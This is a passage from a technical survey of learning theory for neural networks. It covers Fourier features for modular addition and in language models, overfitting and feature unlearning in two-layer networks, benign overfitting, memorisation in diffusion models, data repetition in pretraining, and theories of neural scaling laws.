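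### Do the explanations assume the waves?

He and colleagues write the weights as sums of waves from the start. Wang and colleagues object that this assumes waves are relevant to modular addition, and they start from the training data instead. For each first number a, they make a table whose entry for b and c is the probability that the second number is b and the label is c. When the weights are small and every label is equally common for each a, these tables determine the leading part of the gradient.

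For modular addition with complete data, an entry in the table for a is 1/p if c = a + b and zero otherwise. Multiplying a list by this table shifts the list by a places and divides each entry by p. Shifts can be applied in any order, so the tables for all values of a share a set of eigenvectors. If shifting an eigenvector by one place multiplies it by ρ, each entry must be ρ times its neighbour. Shifting the list p times returns it to its original position, so ρᵖ = 1. The eigenvectors are therefore waves that complete a whole number of cycles over the length of the list. The training equations separate by frequency when written in terms of these waves.

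The same method works for XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. The shared eigenvectors are now the Hadamard vectors, whose entries all have equal size and differ only in sign. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew were concentrated on these vectors, as predicted.

The objection is fair as a point about explanation, but it does not invalidate the earlier proofs. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so writing it that way assumes nothing about what the network will learn. The earlier proofs did depend on knowing in advance that this description would make the equations separate. Marchetti and colleagues had already given the appropriate description for every finite group, which includes XOR. The new method has the advantage of finding the description from the data, without anyone having to recognise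 the group.

Its approximations also cover only the leading terms of the gradient in a particular training regime. In a small test with p = 7, about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of those neurons.

### Fourier features in language models

Pretrained language models also represent numbers with waves. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues reported that the embeddings of number tokens, the vectors a model uses to represent them, contain strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also found periodic features in the mechanisms that models use for addition, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark in 2025. The theory of Kunin and colleagues followed these discoveries and cites them, so it did not predict them. The experiments on small networks came before the discoveries in language models, in 2023.

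The theory would not have predicted those periods either, because one-hot codes make all frequencies equally strong and the random competition described by He and colleagues favours none of them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the periods to the text. They found the same three periods in transformers, recurrent models and older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs.

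A strong wave in a model's embeddings is therefore limited evidence that the model can use it. Fu and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. The classifier scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer with 300 million parameters, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger wave of period 10 after training on the same text, but the classifier scored at chance on its embeddings. The LSTM's embeddings also varied widely in ways unrelated to the last digit, and this variation hid the signal.

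Replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random, according to how often each number appeared overall, preserved the transformer's waves but reduced its score to chance. The usable features depended on the words and other numbers around each number. These features also developed smoothly during pretraining, without the sudden transition seen in grokking.

Models trained only on addition match the shallow theory more closely. Fu and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from a carry, so the task contains modular addition. The models developed clean features with periods 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers tested. In base 15, the periods were 3, 5 and 15.

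When every number and every sum fitted in a single token, no part of the task was modular, and the features varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights. Of two runs with AdamW, one grokked and the other never generalised.

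## Learning the signal first and the noise later

In the grokking experiments, networks memorised their training data long before they could answer new questions. When labels are noisy, a network can instead learn their predictable part first and memorise the noise much later. Montanari and Urbani calculated when each stage happens in a wide two-layer network.

The labels follow a single-index model with added noise of variance τ². The network's output is (1/m) Σ a_r σ(w_r·x), where every inner vector w_r has length 1. The output weights a_r start equal and stay equal in the calculation, so a single number a describes them. The number of examples n grows in proportion to the number of inner weights md, with ratio α = n/(md). "Overparameterised" here means α < 1, and the main example uses α = 0.3, or about three inner weights per example.

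### What the theory tracks

Saad and Solla could describe online training by the current overlaps between weight vectors, because every example was new. When training reuses examples, the current weights depend on earlier errors on those same examples, so the equations must account for earlier training. Dynamical mean field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials, does this by tracking the inner products between weight vectors at two different times, and how much a small push at one time changes the weights later. It also tracks the output weights and each neuron's overlap q with the hidden direction u. As n and d grow together, these quantities stop varying randomly from run to run and follow a closed set of equations.

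Celentano, Cheng and Montanari proved in 2021 that such equations are exact in the limit, but solving them requires averages over complicated random processes, as Montanari (2025) explains in *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*. Montanari and Urbani therefore simplify the loss. The network's error on example i is a random function of the weights because x_i is random, and they replace these n functions with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances. The loss is still non-convex and the neurons still interact, but the averages now have explicit formulas. Simulations of actual networks with 200 input dimensions and up to 512 neurons agreed closely with the solutions.

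### Three periods of training

The output weights start at a size of about 1, which is the mean-field scaling. Time is measured so that neurons move a distance of about 1 per unit of time.

| Time | Output weights | Training and test error | Overlap with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 1 | Fall together | Rises |
| Between 1 and m | Between 1 and √m | Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant, gap remains small | Changes little at first |
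| About m and later | About √m | Training error falls to zero, test error rises | Falls to about 1/√m |

In the simplest case, the target uses the same function σ as the neurons. By the end of the first period, a and q are both close to 1, and the network predicts as well as the label noise allows. A finite network differs slightly from this ideal solution, and the difference in a grows in proportion to t/m. This difference is negligible until t is comparable to m, when overfitting begins.

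In the last period the network loses the features it had learned, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. In terms of the Hermite polynomials of the previous sections, if every neuron has overlap q with u, the network reproduces the degree-k part of the target multiplied by aqᵏ. When a = q = 1, every part is correct. But neurons that all point along u respond identically and cannot fit the noise, so they have to spread out into other directions, which lowers q. In the numerical solutions, aq stays close to 1, which keeps the linear part correct but multiplies the degree-k part by about a^(1−k). At a = 10, only a tenth of the quadratic part and a hundredth of the cubic part remain. The network keeps little more than the linear part, which a kernel method could have learned without learning any features.

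The best time to stop training is therefore the end of the first period. Early stopping is an old remedy for overfitting, and its theory was already well developed for linear models. This calculation extends that theory to a network that learns features.

### Why small output weights cannot fit noise

Suppose the labels are pure noise ε_i and the network fits them exactly. The average of ε_i f(x_i) over the training set must then equal τ². Since the output is an average over neurons, so is this quantity, and each neuron contributes its correlation with the noise multiplied by a.

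One neuron cannot correlate strongly with noise on many examples. For a nearly linear neuron, the best choice of w points along Σ ε_i x_i and gives a correlation of about τ√(d/n). More neurons do not help, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. Fitting the noise therefore requires

a ≥ τ√(n/d) = τ√(αm),

up to a constant that depends on the activation. With 10,000 neurons, α = 0.3 and τ = 1, the output weights must reach about 55.

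If we freeze the output weights at 1 and set τ = 1, the estimate implies that the network can fit noise only when n is at most about d. Montanari and Urbani solved their equations for this case and found a threshold of n/d ≈ 1.18 in very wide networks. With 1,000 input dimensions and 10,000 neurons, the network has ten million inner weights but can fit only about 1,180 random labels.

The limit depends on the inner vectors having length 1, because longer inner vectors in a ReLU network could make up for small output weights.

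### Frozen and trained output weights

The lazy scaling corresponds to much larger output weights, a = γ√m, where γ does not depend on the width. Montanari and Urbani first froze these weights and trained on pure noise. Gradient flow reached zero training error only if γ exceeded a threshold that rises with α. Montanari gives three points on this curve for τ = 1:

| Frozen value of γ | Network fits the noise if α is below |
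|---|---|
| 5/9 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.605 |
| 10/7 | 0.835 |

Near the threshold, training time grows as the inverse square of the distance to it, so halving the distance quadruples the training time.

If the output weights also train and γ starts below the threshold, the training error first levels off, as it would with a frozen outer layer. Then, at times of order m, γ grows to the threshold and the training error goes to zero. The inner weights adjust much faster than the output weights, so at each moment the training error is close to what it would be if the output weights had been frozen at their current values. Calculations with a frozen outer layer therefore also describe the late training of a network in which both layers train. Whether the agreement becomes exact in wide networks is an open problem.

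When the labels contain a predictable signal, a lazy start gives much worse predictions. The neurons' larger movements from a lazy start are at right angles to u, so the network learns only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as extra noise.

For example, let the target and the activation be the same function, with a variance of 0.9 from its linear part and 0.5 from its quadratic part, and let the label noise have variance 0.09. For a lazy start with frozen output weights, their formula for the mean squared test error becomes

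0.09 + 0.5 + 0.5γ².

The first term is the label noise, the second is the quadratic part that the network failed to learn, and the third comes from the neurons' own quadratic responses, which add up to a random function. At α = 0.262, the theory gives the following results:

| Output weights | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at √m | Falls to zero at times of order 1 | 1.09 |
| Start at a small multiple of √m, then train | Falls to zero at times of order m | Rises to about 0.68 |
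| Start at 1, then train | Falls to 0.09, then to zero after times of order m | Falls to 0.09, then rises to about 0.68 |
| Frozen at 1 | Falls to 0.09 and stays there | Falls to 0.09 and stays there |

Always predicting zero would give a test error of 1.49. The value of 0.68 is lower than 1.09 because trained output weights stop growing near the smallest size that lets the network fit the labels.

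The near-ideal result in the last row depends on the choice of target, for which output weights of 1 happen to be exactly the right size. If the target were three times as large, a network frozen at 1 could not reproduce it, because its inner vectors cannot grow to compensate. Freezing the outer layer at a small value limits how much signal the network can fit as well as how much noise.

Larger initial output weights can sometimes help. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies an infinitely wide network trained with large batches, in which the inner weights again align quickly and the output weights change slowly. In this analysis, a strong leading non-linear term in the data causes the network to lose the features it has learned, and starting with larger output weights counteracts this.

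Montanari and Urbani find that when the activation has a quadratic part, the equations also reproduce the pattern Vyas and colleagues saw under the lazy scaling, where test error first fell and then rose with width. At finite width m, the neurons overlap with u by about 1/√m, which is probably just enough to learn some of the quadratic part of the target. This advantage disappears as m grows.

### What is proved about the timing

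The three periods come from numerical solutions and heuristic expansions of the approximate equations. Montanari and Urbani also prove two simpler results about the original network without using the Gaussian approximation.

The first result limits how early overfitting can start. The speed of each output weight is at most proportional to the square root of the training error, and gradient flow never increases that error. Starting from a₀, the output weights can therefore grow at most linearly, to a₀ + a₁t for some constant a₁. For a bounded activation, the gap between test and training error is then at most of order

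(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m.

The gap stays small as long as t is well below m^(1/4). For 10,000 neurons, m^(1/4) is only 10, but in the approximate theory overfitting starts at times of order 10,000. If the output weights are frozen, the growth term a₁t disappears and the gap stays small at all times.

The second theorem shows that the network follows the mean-field equations until a time of order (log m)^(1/3), with an error slightly larger than 1/√m + 1/√d. This confirms the beginning of the first period. Neither theorem shows that the network eventually fits the noise or loses its features.

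In these results n grows in proportion to m, so they do not show whether the extra neurons or the extra data delay overfitting. Montanari restates the first theorem with √(d/n) in place of 1/√m. In that form, having more examples per input dimension keeps the gap small.

### When fitting noisy labels does no harm

In the calculation above, fitting the noise ruins the predictions. Other theorems describe benign overfitting, in which a network fits every noisy label and still predicts almost as well as possible.

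A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a linear predictor with d Gaussian inputs must fit noise ε_i, of variance τ², on each of n examples. Adding (ε_i/d) x_i to its weights changes the prediction on example i by about ε_i, because x_i·x_i is close to d. On a new input, the prediction changes by only about ε_i/√d, because two random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Together, the n corrections add an error of variance τ²n/d to the prediction on a new input. With 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, that is 1% of the noise variance.

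Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for a network with output weights frozen at +1/m and −1/m. Each input consists of two patches, and every neuron responds to both. One patch contains a signal vector μ multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the class, and the other contains Gaussian noise with variance s² per coordinate. A fixed share of the training labels is flipped. Gradient descent fits all the labels, including the flipped ones. Whether this is harmful depends on the size of

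n‖μ‖⁴/(s⁴d).

If this ratio is large enough, the test error is close to the share of flipped labels, which is the lowest possible. If it is too small, overfitting is harmful, and the transition is sharp.

Multiplying each training input by its label and adding the results gives a vector whose response to a new input is about n‖μ‖² from the signal and about s²√(nd) from the noise. The ratio above is the square of the signal response divided by the square of the noise response. With s = 1, 100 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the ratio exceeds 1 when the signal is longer than about 3.2, even though the noise vector in each input has a length of about 100.

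These theorems do not contradict Montanari and Urbani, because the assumptions differ in three ways. Kou and colleagues need many more dimensions than examples, so each noisy label has a nearly separate direction. In Montanari and Urbani's setting, n/d equals αm, which grows with the width, so corrections for different examples interfere. Kou and colleagues also let the inner vectors grow, so small frozen output weights don't prevent the network from fitting noise. Finally, they count classification errors, and a small disturbance to the output rarely changes its sign.

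Overfitting can also be benign when the dimension stays fixed and the number of examples grows. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) shows this by adding neurons that initially respond only to inputs in very small regions of a sphere. Training produces a smooth function that captures the signal, plus narrow spikes that fit the remaining errors at the training points. As the spikes become narrower, a new input is less likely to fall on one. The excess test error goes to zero, and it stays small however long training continues. This relies on the special initialisation. Ordinary neurons respond to about half of all inputs, so using them to fit one noisy label also changes predictions far away.

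### Diffusion models generalise before they memorise

Image generators provide a direct test of whether large networks also learn in two stages. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. During training, the network receives images with added noise and learns to predict that noise. A network that minimised the training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so it must stop short of the minimum to produce new ones.

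Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of faces, reduced to 32 × 32 grey pixels. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

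The networks produced good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,000 images, that would be 300,000 steps, leaving about 200,000 steps in which the images are both good and new. With fewer than about 330 images, memorisation would start before the images become good. With 32,768 images, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million steps.

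Bonnaire and colleagues also used the entire training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had been trained on each of its images equally often. Memorisation still began later for larger sets, so the delay does not arise only because each image in a larger set is used less often.

Wider networks learned and memorised faster. The learning and memorisation times were both inversely proportional to the width W, so memorisation began after a time proportional to n/W. Montanari and Urbani found that larger networks overfit later, but they increase the amount of data along with the network. Doubling W roughly quadruples the number of parameters in these image models. If the number of images also quadruples, n/W doubles and memorisation starts twice as late.

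The agreement is more about timing than mechanism. Bonnaire and colleagues explain their results with a random-features model, which cannot learn or lose features. As with a constant kernel, each pattern of error shrinks at a rate set by an eigenvalue. A group of large eigenvalues, which do not depend on n, corresponds to learning the general shape of the data. A group of much smaller eigenvalues corresponds to memorising individual examples, which takes time proportional to n. A delay between learning and memorising can therefore occur without growing output weights or feature learning.

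*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, 2025) also finds that memorisation time is proportional to dataset size, in diffusion models for text as well as images. In practice, this suggests increasing the maximum training time in proportion to the size of the dataset. The number of steps also depends on the optimiser. Bonnaire and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum for their face experiments, while most diffusion models are trained with Adam. On synthetic data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps.

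### Repeated text in language models

A language model trained on each piece of text only once cannot overfit in this way. Its loss on the next piece of text is a test error, because that text is new. Overfitting of this kind becomes a concern when developers run out of new text and train for several epochs, or complete passes through the same text.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which repeating the data for up to about four epochs was nearly as useful as training on fresh data. After that, extra epochs soon contribute almost nothing. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reviews work by Kim and colleagues in which the loss on held-out text rose again with still more training. The point at which repetition stops helping varies with the data. *Train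 Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the small language model SmolLM2, for which mathematical text stopped helping after around ten epochs.

The held-out loss therefore falls, levels off and then rises, as it does in the two-layer network. But many kinds of model overfit in this order, so we cannot tell from the loss curve alone whether a language model loses features or needs larger output weights to memorise. The training objective also matters, since diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, tolerate repeated data much better than ordinary models, which predict the next word.

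Larger language models memorise more of their training data and can do so after fewer repetitions, according to earlier studies reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025). The wider diffusion models also memorised sooner when trained on the same images. The theoretical result that larger networks overfit later applies only if the dataset grows with the model, so a developer who trains a larger model on a fixed amount of text cannot rely on it.

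The limit of about four epochs comes from pretraining and is not a general rule for language models. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models are fine-tuned on long written-out chains of reasoning, repeating the examples works better than adding new ones.

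## Smooth scaling laws from many sudden steps

As developers add parameters, data or computation to a language model, its loss on new text falls in a regular way. Over wide ranges it follows a power law, such as

loss ∝ N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters and α is a constant. Researchers call such a relationship a neural scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured α ≈ 0.083 for most sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. At that rate, doubling the size of a model lowers its loss by about 6%.

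Particular abilities, however, sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. In the search for a single hidden direction, the loss also stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. To reconcile these sudden changes with smooth scaling laws, Michaud and colleagues propose that the total loss is an average over many skills, each of which the model either has or lacks. Suppose the k-th most common skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the model learns the most common skills first. Once the model has learned n skills, the loss above its minimum is proportional to n^(−α).

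They tested this on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Two-layer ReLU networks learned each task abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. But every input included a marker identifying its task, so the tasks were separate from the start. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result without markers.

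### A teacher with unequal neurons

The labels come from a teacher with P neurons,

y = Σ a_p σ(v_p·x), with a_p ∝ p^(−β).

The vectors v_p have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the inputs are Gaussian. With β = 1, the tenth neuron's output weight is a tenth of the first one's. "Overparameterised" here means the student has somewhat more neurons than there are teacher neurons to learn.

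Each student neuron's output weight equals the squared length of its inner vector, so the outer layer changes during training even though it has no parameters of its own.

Take the activation H₄, and let q be the overlap between a student neuron's direction and v_p. While q is small, the escape equation for a single hidden direction gives

q² ≈ 1/(1/q₀² − 8a_p t),

where q₀ is the initial overlap. The overlap becomes large at about t = 1/(8a_p q₀²). In 10,000 dimensions, q₀² is about 0.0001. After 90% of the waiting time q² is still only 0.001, and after 99% it is 0.01. The neuron's length also stays small until its direction is nearly right, so the loss hardly changes and then drops by an amount proportional to a_p². Halving a_p doubles the wait.

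### Adding up the steps

If all initial overlaps are equal, we can choose the unit of time so that the student learns neuron p at time p^β. By time t it has learned the first t^(1/β) neurons. The loss that remains is the sum of a_p² over the others,

L(t) ≈ Σ p^(−2β) over p > t^(1/β) ≈ t^((1−2β)/β)/(2β − 1).

For β = 1 this is 1/t:

| Time | Neurons learned | Remaining loss | Share of it that the next neuron removes |
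|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.645 | 39% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 9% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00995 | 1% |

The first few steps are easy to see in the loss curve, but the later ones merge into a smooth decline.

The other scaling laws follow from the same sum. A student with m neurons can learn about m teacher neurons, which leaves a loss of about m^(1−2β). Computation is proportional to width times training time t, and the most efficient time to stop training is when the student has learned about as many neurons as it can hold. This happens when m ≈ t^(1/β), so computation grows as m^(1+β).

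Each step uses one new example, so in a single run at a fixed learning rate, the loss falls with the number of examples just as it does with time. But noise from single examples can drown out a weak neuron's signal. To learn neuron p, the learning rate must therefore be proportional to a_p, and the number of examples needed then grows as 1/a_p², or p^(2β).

| Quantity that grows | Exponent of the loss | For β = 0.8 | For β = 1 |
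|---|---|---|---|
| Training time at a fixed learning rate | (1−2β)/β | −0.75 | −1 |
| Student width | 1−2β | −0.6 | −1 |
| Examples, with the learning rate chosen for each budget | (1−2β)/(2β) | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Computation at a fixed learning rate | (1−2β)/(1+β) | −0.33 | −0.5 |

Ren and colleagues obtain these exponents, apart from logarithmic factors. They also trained students of different widths with β = 0.8, 2,048 input dimensions and 1,024 teacher neurons. The lowest loss for a given amount of computation fell slightly faster than the predicted power of −1/3, because the teacher has no weaker neurons after the 1,024th.

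### What the proof requires

The simple sum treats each teacher neuron as a separate problem. In a real student, several teacher neurons can attract the same student neuron, and several student neurons can turn towards the same teacher neuron. Small initial weights prevent most of this interference, as in the alternating gradient flows of Kunin and colleagues. Once a student neuron has matched a teacher neuron, that teacher neuron stops attracting the other student neurons. In an earlier analysis, the inner layer was trained without subtracting what the student had already learned, and the required width grew exponentially with the inverse of the smallest output weight.

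The theorem requires an even activation with an information exponent k above 2, which rules out both ReLU and the quadratic activation. The number of examples required is d^(k−1), as for a single hidden direction, multiplied by a power of P. The input dimension must also be far larger than the number of neurons. For ten teacher neurons, at least as many student neurons and a 10% chance of failure, the condition requires more than 10³² dimensions, ignoring constants. The simulation with 2,048 dimensions suggests that the result holds under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

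The power law also requires β > 1/2. For smaller β, most of the loss comes from the many weak neurons, so a student needs about as many neurons as the teacher to reach a small loss.

### Quadratic students with a frozen outer layer

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, found the same exponents for time and width in a student whose output weights are all equal and frozen. The student's output is

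(1/√m) Σ [(w_r·x)² − ‖w_r‖²].

As with ReLU, longer inner vectors make up for the fixed output weights, so the student can match a teacher whose neurons have unequal positive weights.

The waiting time is now proportional to (log d)/a_p, compared with d/a_p for H₄. The exponents are the same in both cases because they depend only on how the waiting time varies with a_p.

The neurons are harder to separate here because rotating the student vectors among themselves leaves the output unchanged, so student neurons can't be matched to individual teacher neurons. Ben Arous and colleagues instead measure how much of each teacher direction lies in the span of the student vectors. They bound the true dynamics between two simpler systems in which the teacher directions do not interact. As d grows, the two bounds meet, and each direction enters the span at a sharply defined time proportional to 1/a_p.

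For β > 1/2, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, whereas a lazy network needs about d². The proof is for training on one example at a time, with the student vectors kept perpendicular and their lengths adjusted at the end. Ordinary gradient descent also produced a power law in a simulation with 3,200 dimensions.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds label noise and weight decay to a similar student with at least d neurons. It calculates the minimum of the loss directly, without following training. The output depends on the weights only through the matrix S = Σ w_r w_rᵀ, up to scale, and weight decay penalises the sum of its eigenvalues. Minimising the loss therefore amounts to estimating a matrix with a few large eigenvalues from noisy measurements, which is a convex problem.

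If the teacher's eigenvalues fall as i^(−β), the excess test error falls as

(n/d)^(−1+1/(2β)),

which is the exponent for examples in the table above. The reason is simple. The noise in the estimate has a variance of about d/n, so a component stands out once its squared strength i^(−2β) exceeds d/n. About (n/d)^(1/(2β)) components pass this test.

This law depends on suitable weight decay. With too little, the student starts to fit noise. For β = 1 and d = 10,000, the test error begins to rise at about 60 examples per dimension, ignoring constants, and peaks when n is comparable to d². In the trained weights, the learned components produce isolated large eigenvalues, and the fitted noise produces a dense group of small ones. Suitable weight decay removes the small ones and does little damage to the large ones. Defilippis and colleagues derive these results from equations that mathematicians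 have proved only for fixed ratios of n to d², but simulations with up to 800 dimensions agree with the results.

### What any learner could achieve

A better training method might have a better exponent. To find the limit, *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) considers an ideal learner that knows everything about the teacher except its inner weights. This learner averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighting each by how well it fits the data, and no method can have a lower expected squared error. The teacher's width is proportional to d, and the labels are noisy.

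Even this learner can recover teacher neuron i only if

(n/d) a_i²/(label noise + remaining error)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. About (n/d)^(1/(2β)) neurons pass. Each of them still contributes an error of about d/n, and each of the others contributes about a_i². For β > 1/2, the total again falls as (n/d)^(−1+1/(2β)). With β = 1, 100 times as much data makes ten times as many neurons recoverable and cuts the error tenfold. Once the learner can recover every neuron, the error falls faster, as 1/n.

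| Study | Exponent for time | Exponent for width | Exponent for examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | (1−2β)/β | 1−2β | (1−2β)/(2β) |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | (1−2β)/β | 1−2β | Same as time, at a fixed learning rate |
| Defilippis and colleagues | Not studied | Not studied | (1−2β)/(2β), later −1 |
| Nguyen and Barbier | Not applicable | 1−2β, in trained students | (1−2β)/(2β), later −1 |

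In experiments with 100 teacher neurons and 200 dimensions, students trained with Adam came close to the ideal exponents but failed to learn roughly 5% of the weakest neurons. The best student had roughly as many neurons as the ideal learner could recover from the available data. Wider students did worse because they fitted noise, as surplus neurons did in the soft committee machine.

The derivation is heuristic, and the numerical check is only partial. The simulations of the ideal learner started with the recoverable neurons already in place, so they confirm the predicted errors but not the predicted number of recoverable neurons.

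A good solution may also exist without any practical method finding it. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, studied teachers whose neurons have output weights of similar size, with n proportional to d². Above a critical amount of data, the ideal learner jumps to a specialised solution. It makes one large transition instead of many steps because there are no strong neurons to learn first. For some targets with Gaussian teacher weights, the time Adam needed to find the specialised solution appeared to grow exponentially with d.

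### Do the steps have to be sudden?

The exponents would be the same if the student learned every neuron gradually. Suppose the part of the loss due to neuron p decays as a_p² exp(−a_p t), with no plateau at all. For β = 1 the total is

∫ p^(−2) exp(−t/p) dp ≈ 1/t,

exactly as it was for sudden steps. More generally, if progress on neuron p depends only on a_p t and finishes quickly enough, the total falls as t^((1−2β)/β) whatever the shape of the individual curves. Ren and colleagues note that their exponent for examples also appears in linear models, which have no sudden steps.

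The ideal learner's jumps also depend on the activation. Nguyen and Barbier assume an activation without a second-degree Hermite term, such as tanh. In the corresponding single-neuron problem, the overlap grows continuously when the activation is |z|, and there is no threshold for ReLU. Nguyen and Barbier still expect the same scaling laws for activations with this term. A smooth power law is therefore compatible with many sudden steps but is not evidence of them.

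### Counting skills in a language model

To apply the explanation to language models, we would need to know that their skills follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues tried to measure this in the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped tokens whose losses had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list.

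When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell roughly as rank to the power −1.24. The scaling law for Pythia implies −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the two compatible. But the scaling exponent α is only the amount by which the power is steeper than −1, so the measurement gives α = 0.24 where the theory needs 0.08. This is very weak evidence for the theory, because the uncertainty is larger than the 0.08 being tested.

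The loss on individual tokens also falls less abruptly than the theory suggests, improving at several model sizes for most tokens. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but concede that a smooth process may be a simpler explanation. Later work such as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea to derive a joint law for model size and data, but assumes the power law of skills without measuring it.

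One prediction can be tested without counting the skills a model has learned. The frequency of a skill corresponds to a_p² in the two-layer network, so α = 2β − 1. Both theories then imply that if the loss falls with model size N as N^(−α), it falls with the amount of data D as D^(−α/(1+α)). Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent for model size is 1/3 after subtracting the loss that no model could avoid. This subtraction makes exponents much larger than the 0.083 measured on the whole loss. The exponent for data should then be 1/4. For Chinchilla, a set of language models trained to measure scaling laws, the original estimate was 0.28 and a later replication gave 0.37. Both are higher than predicted, but they differ from each other by 0.09, so the test is not decisive.

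### Predicting an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict data-scaling exponents from two measured properties of the text, without assuming a list of skills. The correlation between two tokens s positions apart falls as s^(−b). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous s tokens, falls towards its limit as s^(−g).

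With D tokens of training data, random variation in the measured correlations is about 1/√D. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2b)). If it makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the limit falls as

D^(−g/(2b)).

The same comparison between a weakening signal and sampling noise determines how many teacher neurons a student can recover. Here, more data lengthens the context the model can use instead of letting it recover another neuron.

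| Text | g | b | Predicted exponent g/(2b) | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| WikiText (encyclopedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 136 times as much |

Both predictions agreed with the loss of transformers trained from scratch, without being adjusted to fit the loss curves. The method still depends partly on training, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimate g from a trained model's predictions. Different architectures gave consistent values of g, which suggests that it is a property of the text.

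The experiments cover contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas large models use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also expect the theory to fail for shallow networks, because these would learn too slowly within each context. The theory that best predicts real exponents so far therefore probably does not apply to the two-layer network.

### Scaling laws without a power law in the data

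Liu and Gore reject the idea that the exponents come from the data at all. They attribute them to three general features of language models:

- **Training time.** The loss falls as the power −1/3 of training time. They trace this to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, whose gradients shrink as the model learns to make confident predictions.
- **Width.** The loss falls as 1/width, because the model represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another.
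- **Depth.** The loss falls as 1/depth, because many layers do similar work and their errors average out.

At the best shape, width and depth grow together and the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which gives the exponent of 1/3 for model size. On this view, the spread of skills changes only the power laws' coefficients. Fits to the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families are consistent with these exponents, though the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test width and depth well. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments on random walks on graphs in which power-law scaling appeared although the data contained no explicit power law.

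The two accounts describe different limits, so they do not necessarily conflict, even though one gives different exponents for two kinds of text and the other gives 1/3 for all text. Cagnetta and colleagues study models limited only by the amount of data, while Liu and Gore argue that large models, which see most of their text once, are limited by the number of training steps. Training the same architecture for a single pass over texts with different statistics would help distinguish the two accounts. The exponents should change from text to text if the power laws come from the data, but only the coefficients should change if Liu and Gore are right.

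## What changes when the outer layer is trained too

Many of the results so far assume a fixed outer layer, whereas large models train every layer. To compare these cases, let gradient flow move the inner weights at speed η_w and the output weights at speed η_a. Freezing the outer layer means η_a = 0, and ordinary training means η_a = η_w. At the other extreme, η_a is so large that the output weights are always optimal for the current inner vectors. The earlier method of one large inner step followed by regression switches from the frozen extreme to this one. "Overparameterised" here means having more neurons than the target needs.

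### A quantity that training conserves

Take a ReLU network, absorb the constant c into the output weights, and write

g_r = (2/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i

for the push that the training errors give to neuron r. Since σ(z) = zσ'(z) for ReLU, the gradient-flow equations are

dw_r/dt = η_w a_r g_r, da_r/dt = η_a w_r·g_r.

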